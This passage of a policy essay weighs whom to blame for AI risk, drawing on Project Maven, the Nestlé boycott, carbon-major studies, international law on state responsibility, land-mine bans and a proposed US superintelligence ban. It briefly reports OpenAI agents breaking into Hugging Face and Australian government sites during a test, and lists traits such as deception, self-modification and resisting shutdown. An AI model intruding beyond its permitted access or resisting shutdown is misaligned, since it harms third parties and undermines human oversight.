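The 2018 campaign against Google's work on Project Maven passed three of the tests and failed the fourth. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the project, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They correctly said that Google was helping with it. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise.

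The campaign had changed who did the work, and only for a while. Such displacement is likely for ordinary AI services too, because one provider can replace another. If the statement against Anthropic persuaded all the company's customers to leave, most would presumably move to OpenAI or Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how a company that holds back may fall behind without reducing the overall risk much, and how looser commitments then speed up development and encourage everyone to loosen theirs further.

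Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can't take back such a model once they release it, so shaming them after that is too late. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and many of their developers would have little reason to care about a letter from American professors.

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised a letter urging the American government not to restrict these models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined. Anthropic had a commercial reason to decline, because it sells access to closed models, but Google and OpenAI sell such access too. Campaigners worried about displacement may find that the company they have singled out agrees with them on this issue.

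A month earlier, when the American government used export controls against some of Anthropic's models, the company had itself complained that similar capabilities were widely available elsewhere, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web points out that Huang's supporters soon made the same case. Its article argues that restricting one category of capable model only takes the capability away from "the people who follow the rules".

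That is too pessimistic if the restricted company is well ahead, because its competitors then have nothing as good to offer and may take months to catch up. Amodei's own concession also counts against complete displacement. If a leading company accelerates the field, it should slow the field at least a little by holding back, so a defender of Anthropic cannot plausibly accept the concession and also claim that nothing would change if the company gave up its lead.

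### The Nestlé boycott

In the 1970s, campaigners against Nestlé faced a similar problem and partly solved it. Babies in poor countries were falling ill and dying after their mothers fed them infant formula instead of breast milk. The causes were diffuse. Families mixed the powder with dirty water, or used too little because it was expensive. Many mothers could not read the instructions, and several companies sold the product.

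In 1974 the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a pamphlet about how the companies promoted infant formula. They gave out free samples, and some of their saleswomen dressed as nurses. A mother who relied on the samples for long enough could stop producing milk and then have to buy formula. The pamphlet turned a story about poverty and bad water into one about salespeople deceiving mothers.

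A Swiss group translated it under a title that meant "Nestlé kills babies", and Nestlé sued. In 1976 a court in Bern found the title defamatory and gave the activists small fines, but the judge also told Nestlé to reconsider its advertising. The narrower complaint about marketing survived the case and has held up since. In a 2018 working paper, Jesse Anttila-Hughes and colleagues estimated that the availability of formula led to about 66,000 infant deaths in poorer countries in 1981, because families without clean water were using it.

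American activists began a boycott of Nestlé in 1977. Four years later, World Health Organization member states adopted a code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to one, with the United States opposed. The code told manufacturers not to advertise formula to the public, give free samples to mothers or send sales staff to them. Nestlé agreed to follow it in 1984.

The campaigners had accused one company but asked for a code that covered every company. Where governments enforced it, Nestlé's rivals could not hire the saleswomen dressed as nurses. The code was not binding, and activists restarted the boycott in 1988 because they thought Nestlé was breaking its promise. But about three quarters of countries have since put at least part of the code into law. The people who signed the statement against Anthropic have a target as famous as Nestlé was, but they have no comparable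 code to ask for.

Frontier AI companies also lack some of the weaknesses that Nestlé had as the target of a campaign. Photographers could visit sick babies, but an AI catastrophe has no victims yet, and most of the people it would kill are not worried about it. Nestlé could give up its worst marketing and go on selling formula, coffee and chocolate, whereas critics of a frontier company object to its main activity, building ever more capable models. Shoppers who gave up Nestlé's chocolate could also buy from a company that had no part in the harm, while a business that gives up Anthropic's Claude will probably pay another company in the same race.

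### The Carbon Majors

Climate researchers have tried to make a diffuse problem more specific by measuring who contributed what. In 2014 the American researcher Richard Heede published an analysis of 90 fossil fuel and cement producers, which he called the "carbon majors". He collected their production records, some dating back to 1854, and calculated how much carbon dioxide their products had released when used. He then added emissions from the producers' own operations, such as leaked methane.

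The 90 producers accounted for the equivalent of 914 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 63% of all industrial emissions of carbon dioxide and methane between 1751 and 2010. Half of those emissions came in 1986 or later, after scientists at Exxon had made quite accurate forecasts of global warming. This made it much harder for the companies to claim they could not have known.

Two studies published in *Nature* in 2025 linked individual producers to specific harm. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin used models to compare the world's temperatures with and without one company's emissions, then estimated what the extra extreme heat had cost. They estimated that the heat attributable to Chevron cost between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020. Yann Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 heatwaves and found that the combined emissions of 180 producers explained about half of the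 increase in the heatwaves' intensity since pre-industrial times. Even the emissions of one of the smaller producers were enough to make possible 16 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

These figures establish causation but don't prove guilt. Drivers and power stations burned most of the fuel, and an accountant could just as easily assign the same carbon to them. Campaigners who want to blame Exxon need to cite its scientists' forecasts of warming as well as its emissions.

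The companies that are easiest to shame also don't account for most of the problem. Fifty of Heede's 90 producers were investor-owned, and together they caused about 22% of industrial emissions. The rest of the 90 producers' share came from state-owned companies and from states themselves, which don't have shareholders to embarrass. Chevron, the largest of the investor-owned companies, caused about 3.5%. Companies can also reduce the emissions attributed to them by selling assets. When BP sold its Alaskan business to Hilcorp, a private company, in 2020, future emissions from those oilfields became attributable to Hilcorp.

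This research has given lawyers and legislators evidence they can use. Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 to charge large fossil fuel producers for the costs of climate change. But by the end of 2025 no court had ordered an oil company to pay damages for warming, even though researchers had calculated individual companies' shares to a fraction of a percent.

Nobody can work out such a share for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two companies could train models with the same amount of computing power and create very different dangers if only one tested its model properly. Climate scientists can also study past heatwaves, whereas a campaigner who says that OpenAI or Anthropic accounts for a fifth of the risk of an AI catastrophe has no past catastrophe to study and no common unit for comparing the companies' contributions.

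## Naming states

A government can impose rules on every AI developer in its territory, which no company can do to its rivals. In the Delphi survey, experts rated governments about as responsible for addressing AI risks as developers. But an accused government can reply that it has never trained a frontier model, that other governments are no stricter, or that holding back would let an enemy take the lead.

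### Racing, failing to regulate and blocking agreements

Campaigners accuse states of three rather different things, and the evidence for each varies from one government to another.

A state races if it spends money or drops safety rules to get more powerful AI before a rival does. The United States more or less says it is racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the president in September 2026, when executives were calling for a slowdown: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

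In Washington, though, "race" often means a contest for customers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Another adviser called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The administration has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it were in an all-out race for superintelligence.

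On the public evidence, the accusation fits China less well. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the country's main AI strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led project would require.

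A secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Much of this reading of China also comes from one circle of researchers. The Transformer article is by a co-author of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, whose work Rendall and colleagues also rely on. Still, the article quotes analysts at the Carnegie Endowment and Brookings who have a similar view of Chinese policy.

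The charge of failing to regulate fits the American federal government best. Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led politicians to sacrifice domestic rules. Both parties talk this way. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". The government can hardly claim to have no power over the companies, since it used export controls against some of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

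China does regulate its developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to assess the security of public chatbots and register them, although these rules mostly concern political content. In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke credited the government with "meaningful steps on governance and safety", but noted that China had no broad AI law.

It is harder to accuse a state of blocking an agreement, because no treaty against uncontrollable AI has advanced far enough for anyone to block. But states have refused to join weaker agreements. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and China did not endorse a 2024 blueprint on military AI that about 60 other countries supported.

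Refusing to talk can also prevent an agreement. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. In spring 2026, American conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. But around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent.

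### What the law says about lax governments

Only the charge of failing to regulate has much basis in international law. No general rule forbids states from racing to build advanced AI, and states are free to refuse a treaty.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the basic rules of state responsibility in articles completed in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its ministries, legislature, courts and army is attributable to it, but a private company's conduct usually isn't unless the state directed or controlled it. According to the lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents also intruded into Australian government websites. Australia could not treat these intrusions as an American attack, because nobody in the American government ordered them. It could only complain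 about what that government had itself done or failed to do.

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm even if nobody knows who caused it. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

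States have a duty to prevent activities in their territory from causing significant harm to other countries. The standard is due diligence, so a state must make a serious effort but does not have to guarantee success. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change, a harm to which every country contributes.

Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for emissions from private companies. The court answered that responsibility did not require attributing those emissions to a state, because the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate, not the emissions themselves. A state is responsible if it "fails to take all measures which were within its power".

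Governments also disagreed about causation. Some said that climate change was too diffuse for anyone to prove that a particular state had caused a particular harm. Others wanted the court to presume causation. The court rejected both positions and separated two questions that the parties had run together:

- Has a state broken its obligations? Nobody has to prove damage to show this.
- Does it owe compensation? For this, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its losses.

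The court acknowledged that the causal link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, but said it was not impossible to prove. Foster (2025), an international lawyer at the University of Auckland, describes this part of the opinion as sketching a pathway for establishing causation. The court did not apply the test to any country.

Under a rule of the International Law Commission, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them responsible, though it cannot recover more than it lost. More often, states commit separate wrongs that contribute to the same damage. The court said that an injured state could then pursue any one of them alone, and that a court might allocate part of the damage to each. A government therefore cannot escape responsibility just by pointing to others that were equally lax.

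This is useful for anyone who wants to blame a government for AI risk. They would need to show only that the government had not done what it reasonably could, not that stronger rules in that one country would have prevented a catastrophe.

### Can a state break the duty before anyone is hurt?

The climate was already changing when the court gave its opinion, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened. In 2007 the court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide takes place. If the same rule applied to AI, no government could be in breach until it was too late to prevent the catastrophe. The climate opinion suggests otherwise, since it treats a lack of diligence as wrongful in itself, but the judges did not need to consider a danger that was still hypothetical.

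A 2015 case is more encouraging. Costa Rica had built a road along its border with Nicaragua without first studying the environmental effects. Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm, but the court found that Costa Rica had broken its duty to carry out the study. By analogy, a government might do wrong by failing to require a risk assessment before a company trains a system that could escape control, even if nothing goes wrong.

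The International Law Commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm cover activities with a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", so a government could not dismiss a small chance of AI catastrophe as too unlikely to count. But the articles apply only to harm with physical causes and effects, so they would probably cover an engineered pathogen but not a gradual loss of human influence.

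Other parts of the climate opinion are harder to apply to AI. The court could rely on treaties that set out states' commitments and on science that can determine each country's total emissions. Governments have agreed on very little about frontier AI, so an accused government can say that its efforts were reasonable by the standards of the time. The court also held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to all other states, so even a country that has suffered no damage can demand that a violation stop. A similar duty would be very useful for a risk that threatens everyone, but no court has extended it to AI.

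Such a case would also be hard to bring. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has not given one. Campaigners can use the law to make their accusation more precise, but they will mostly have to argue it in public.

### When blame becomes a reason to race

Suppose a campaigner in Washington warns that China is recklessly racing towards superintelligence. Some listeners will conclude that both countries should stop, and others that America had better build it first.

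In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of talking about an AI race as well as those of an actual race, including that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely. Accusing a foreign rival may mobilise many people, much as coverage of the steel industry turned Americans against Japan, but for the opposite of what the campaigner wanted. In the racing model, greater enmity alone makes a disaster more likely.

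Companies began using warnings about China early on. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can attach the word "China" to anything and get it done.

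Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The most dangerous fiction*, a book chapter first circulated in 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the race to AGI is real, but that it is between American companies, which use China to justify it.

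Corporate lobbying is probably only part of the explanation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) puts more weight on officials and policy pundits who see AI as a matter of national security because it has military as well as civilian uses. These officials and pundits may sincerely hold that view.

A false story can become true if each government acts on it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and Chinese retaliation as snowballing, and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The rhetoric also weakens the people in China who want restraint. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails.

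People who think the rivalry is real reply that refusing to criticise China for fear of encouraging hawks would leave people unprepared for a real danger. China's government could also change its priorities much faster than foreign scholars could notice. In a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and that a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, then use part of it to slow down and make its systems safe.

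Rendall and colleagues accept that lasting totalitarian rule is a reasonable fear but doubt the plan, which assumes that China would neither attack before falling hopelessly behind nor refuse the terms offered afterwards. A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that such a race is self-defeating, because if superintelligence would give its owner unbeatable military power, a rival has a very strong reason to sabotage the project or go to war to stop it.

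The reply therefore gives America a reason to keep watching China and protecting its own technology. It is a much weaker argument that denouncing China would make anyone safer, because even a true accusation can increase the total risk.

### Does shaming change what governments do?

Most research on shaming states is about human rights. In a 2008 paper, the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries between 1975 and 2000, comparing how much criticism they received from the UN, the news media and groups such as Amnesty International with how they behaved afterwards. Criticized governments often improved political rights but continued or even increased killings and torture. She suggested that some were using one kind of abuse to offset improvements elsewhere. If so, a government that campaigners shamed into testing AI models might compensate by secretly racing to build more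 advanced ones.

Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, looked for this offsetting in her data. It happens only if criticism improves something and that improvement leads the government to do something worse. They pointed out that her results for the two kinds of rights came partly from different countries and years. So they used the same period for both, 1984 to 2001, and filled in missing population figures, which gave them 2,173 observations, each covering one country in one year.

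Amnesty's criticism then had only a slight effect on political rights, which could easily have been chance, so there was no clear improvement for governments to offset. The apparent increase in killings, torture, political imprisonment and disappearances was statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for one previous year of abuse, but not when they adjusted for three. Amnesty probably criticises countries where abuses are already getting worse, which can make the criticism look like the cause.

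They also tested a claim about countries that ratify the main treaty on civil and political rights. On scales from 0 to 2, these countries scored 0.06 higher on freedom of association and 0.05 lower on disappearances. If governments had swapped one for the other, each point gained on association would have come with a loss of roughly 0.8 points on disappearances. But the estimated link between the two scores was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

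So there is little evidence that shaming makes governments switch to worse abuses, but the same data do not show that it helps much. *Seeing Double* (Hafner-Burton and Ron, 2009) found that opinions depend partly on method, with case studies tending towards optimism and statistical studies towards doubt. In the Latin American successes, local activists got information past their own governments to allies abroad, who then persuaded the American government to change its policy. An average across all countries includes many where nobody could do this.

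The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. In 2018 Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied tens of thousands of recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members comment on each other's human rights records. Governments went easier on their strategic partners than on other countries, but were more likely to accept recommendations from partners. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since a government can easily accept a recommendation without acting on it. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that partners have more influence because a leader who gives in to a rival looks weak at home and may gain support by being defiant, whereas a quarrel with an ally endangers a valuable relationship. States therefore go easiest on the countries that their criticism is most likely to influence.

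None of these studies is about AI, and human rights may be the easier case, because a government can stop torturing prisoners without worrying that a rival will get ahead.

### Who should do the accusing

France's nuclear tests are a closer comparison, because they involved a weapons programme that the government considered vital. From 1966 France exploded bombs in the air over Polynesia, and fallout drifted across the Pacific. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand, both friendly countries, took France to the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand sent a warship to the test zone with a government minister on board. France kept testing despite an interim order from the court. But in 1974 it announced that it would stop testing in the air, and the court held that the promise was binding.

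The accusation against France was true, it mobilised people, and nobody else started exploding bombs over the Pacific in France's place. But France gave up only the atmospheric tests, whose fallout had angered its critics most. It moved its testing underground and continued until 1996.

Americans are the most promising accusers of the American government over AI. They can truthfully say that it has failed to regulate its companies, and they can vote against the politicians responsible. A federal law would stop a cautious company's customers from moving to a reckless American competitor. Foreign developers could still catch up. But *The Manhattan Trap* describes the United States and its allies as uniquely placed to build superintelligence, so American restraint would probably reduce the risk more than anyone else's.

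Chinese citizens have far less freedom to accuse their government. Chinese scientists and countries that have good relations with Beijing may be best able to press it. American officials are badly placed to do so while their own government promises to win the AI race.

American campaigners will still have to answer the charge that they want their country to disarm alone. The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s answered it by pressing the American government for a halt by both superpowers that each could verify. Its supporters therefore did not have to claim that the Soviet Union was harmless or solely to blame. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. The freeze never happened, and historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to the arms treaty of 1987.

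## Condemning an act instead of an actor

Campaigners can also start without a culprit. They can name an act that nobody should be allowed to commit, persuade governments to ban it, and then accuse any company or government that breaks the ban.

### How land mines became shameful

A 1980 protocol allowed armies to lay anti-personnel mines if they followed certain rules, such as not aiming them at civilians. To condemn an army, critics had to show that it had broken these rules, which was often hopeless. In Cambodia, several factions had mined the same countryside, mostly without keeping maps, so a farmer who lost a leg could rarely find out whose mine it was.

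The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992, avoided the question of who was to blame by condemning the weapon whoever used it. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, describes how campaigners "grafted" the new norm onto the existing rule that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers. Because mines explode under civilians and soldiers alike, campaigners could present every use of them as a breach of that rule.

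Members of the 1997 Ottawa treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. A government that breaks the promise can't defend itself by saying its cause was just or its minefields were well marked. Rebel groups can't join a treaty between states, but the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of them to sign a similar promise.

Mines had already maimed thousands of people when that campaign began, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Lasers designed to blind soldiers are a closer precedent. Governments banned them in 1995, before any army was known to have used them in battle, so there was no perpetrator to condemn. The ban covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and armies kept the ones they use to measure distances. This made the ban easier for governments to accept than a ban on superintelligence would be.

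The mine ban has also been weakest where governments feel most threatened. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia might attack them next. Members took almost thirty years to start leaving over a dangerous neighbour, but a ban on superintelligence would face that problem from the first day.

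### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave their 2025 book a title that works like a prohibition, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it or why. If they are right, it is pointless to ask whether an American company would be more responsible than a Chinese one. They want an international treaty under which nobody could run more than a small number of advanced AI chips without monitoring, and they suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips from 2024.

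The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for something less drastic. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, among them Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. A short preamble mentions that leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, but the demand itself contains no accusation. Signatories only had to agree on the rule, whereas the people who later signed the statement against Anthropic agreed to target the company without agreeing on what it should do.

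A company could keep doing everything it does today and still comply with a rule against superintelligence alone, until the day it built one. Anyone who takes Yudkowsky and Soares seriously will want the law to apply earlier.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to do this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September 2026. Legislators in Britain have a bill with the same aim, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill has three main restrictions, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026):

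- It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning a system that beats people at most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- It would pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and has written rules.
- It would ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design biological weapons.

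Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is grafting in Price's sense, since nearly everyone already accepts that a private company may not build an atomic bomb.

The sponsors still name some culprits. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", and the announcement also cited the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But people who work for these companies can support a ban without admitting wrongdoing. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety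 researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it.

Others who worry about AI declined to support the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he accepts that a pause lasting years might be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. The objection to acting unilaterally is the familiar one about replaceability, because an American law would not bind a laboratory in China. The sponsors answer that the bill would also make the government seek international agreements against superintelligence. That is a sensible aim, but the American ban would take effect whether or not other countries agreed.

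Casar has since proposed something narrower. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs and builds better AI). He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna had already planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

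### What makes an act easy to condemn

Whether any of these bans would produce a believable culprit depends on the act it forbids. The ideal act would meet four conditions.

1. Outsiders can observe it. An inspector can count the mines in a warehouse.
2. It is separable from work that people want to allow. An army can give up mines and keep its rifles.
3. It is attributable to someone. The Ottawa treaty helps here by banning stockpiles as well as use, because a stockpile has an owner even when a buried mine does not.
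4. It is wrong before any harm occurs, so that campaigners needn't wait for a catastrophe.

The table scores four acts that campaigners might choose.

| Act | Observable | Separable | Attributable | Wrong before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Only once there is a rule |
| Releasing a model without evaluation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
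| Breaking a published safety pledge | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automating AI research | Barely | Barely | Yes | Disputed |

Training above a threshold is hard to hide. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about 40% of its top speed, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A developer with 10,000 of them would need about a month to reach 10²⁵, and would use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes. (With the eight chips that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow, it would take about a century.)

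A threshold measures the size of a project, not its danger. By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, and most people would regard them as ordinary products. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as developers find more efficient methods. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about an eighth as many in two years, and its developer could train it legally. People also have no instinct that exceeding 10²⁵ is wrong, but they could learn to disapprove of it, as they have with speeding.

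Releasing a powerful model without testing it is much easier to condemn, because people already expect companies to test drugs and aircraft before selling them. Outsiders can see a release, but they need access to the company's work to judge its tests. A law requiring tests before release would also come too late for some dangers. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test.

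Condemning a broken pledge has the advantage that the company wrote the rule itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Some had published nothing by then, which anyone could check online. But pledges are often vague, and a company can avoid breaking one by withdrawing it first. California's SB 53 limits such withdrawals by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although the developers still choose most of what they promise.

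Automating AI research does worst in the table, although it may be closest to what people fear. It happens inside the company, so it is hard to observe from outside. When METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research, it relied on the company's internal data. It is also hard to say where the forbidden act begins. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that scientists in many fields want to use AI to speed up their work. An engineer at a frontier company might use the same coding assistant as a biologist. A ban could forbid AI systems from running experiments on new models without human approval, but an employee who approved every request out of fatigue would still satisfy it.

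Campaigners face a trade-off because the acts that are easiest to see and condemn are only loosely connected to the danger, while the act most closely connected to it is hard to define. Of the four acts, I would start with release without evaluation, widened to include powerful models that a company uses only internally. If a company skipped the tests, the public could understand any excuse it gave without help from a computer scientist.

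### Would the bill ban today's AI?

The Sanders–Casar bill has trouble with the second condition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the bill counts any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor, and lists six. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The list includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models already "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. If they are right, the bill would outlaw AI that companies are already selling.

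Because the bill uses the word "possess", it could, read literally, make a criminal of a student who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That seems less of a problem, since a law that required intent would miss nearly everyone who runs a frontier company.

Supporters can reply that the bill's purpose is to cover some existing systems. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, so a company might be able to repair a model instead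 of destroying it.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the bill is confused, but it implies that the bill is much more drastic than its title. Someone who supports a ban on superintelligence may not support a ban on a program they already use. The land-mine treaty suggests a partial solution. It also outlawed things governments already owned, but gave them four years to destroy stockpiles and ten to clear minefields. A similar deadline for removing listed traits, with clearer definitions, would give companies a chance to comply before being called criminals.

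### Responsibility without blame

A prohibition of this kind would not stop a gradual loss of human influence, because there is no single act to ban. Governments can't forbid managers to buy useful software. Iris Marion Young developed her "social connection model" of responsibility for problems that arise from many ordinary decisions like these.

In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, Young imagines a single mother called Sandy. A developer buys her building to convert it, so she has to move. Flats near her job are too expensive and buses from cheaper areas are slow, so she spends her savings on a car. She finds a small flat she can just afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. Sandy and her two children now face homelessness, although everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and most were polite.

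Young calls this structural injustice. She thinks the usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, works badly for it. Singling out a few wrongdoers tends to clear everybody else. The model also treats wrongdoing as a departure from acceptable background conditions, when here the normal conditions are the problem. And people who hear an accusation put their energy into defending themselves. She proposes instead a forward-looking responsibility that all contributors share and can meet only by acting together.

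Sharing a responsibility doesn't mean sharing it equally. Young suggests four things to consider when deciding who should do what:

- Power is how much influence someone has over the process.
- Privilege is how much someone benefits from it. Those who benefit can usually afford to change.
- Interest is how much someone stands to gain from a change. Young includes the victims here, since they know most about what is wrong.
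- Collective ability is how easily someone can act through a group that already exists, such as a union or a church.

AI developers meet the criteria of both power and privilege. They decide whether a product helps officials make decisions or makes the decisions itself, and they earn money either way. They also have the resources to study how their customers' organisations change after a few years of automation.

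Investors have less control over products but can attach conditions to their money. Some of them have divided interests. A teachers' pension fund, for example, might profit from shares in a company that makes teachers unnecessary. Young would probably tell the members to raise this with the fund together, because the fund is unlikely to act on a letter from one teacher.

Governments have the most power, since they can tax automation, keep humans in command of the police and enforce rules on every company in their territory. But they may lose the motive to use that power if they come to depend on AI companies for revenue. Citizens therefore have a duty to press governments to act while votes and strikes can still influence them.

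An individual user has almost no power, though she may have more to lose than anyone else if the software takes over her job. Users gain power by acting together, as some 11,500 American film and television writers did when they went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract did not ban AI, but it prevented studios from requiring writers to use it or treating its output as a writer's work. The writers harshly criticized studio executives, but their power came from their union, and they could have asked for the same terms without blaming anyone.

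Young argues that the people likely to suffer should have duties, because they have the strongest reason to act and others may misunderstand what they need. This may seem unfair, and the argument is more convincing for a screenwriter with a union than for a warehouse worker without one.

### Nussbaum's objection

In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues against Young that people who have a responsibility to help change an unjust structure, but do nothing for years, are at fault for their inaction. If responsibility were purely forward-looking, the task would always lie ahead of them, and they could never be blamed for having neglected it.

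A senator might learn in 2026 that automation could leave citizens without any influence, and agree that legislators should act. By 2036 she might have attended many conferences on the subject but proposed nothing. On Young's model, she would then have the same duty as in 2026. Nussbaum would say that she is also to blame for failing to act during those ten years.

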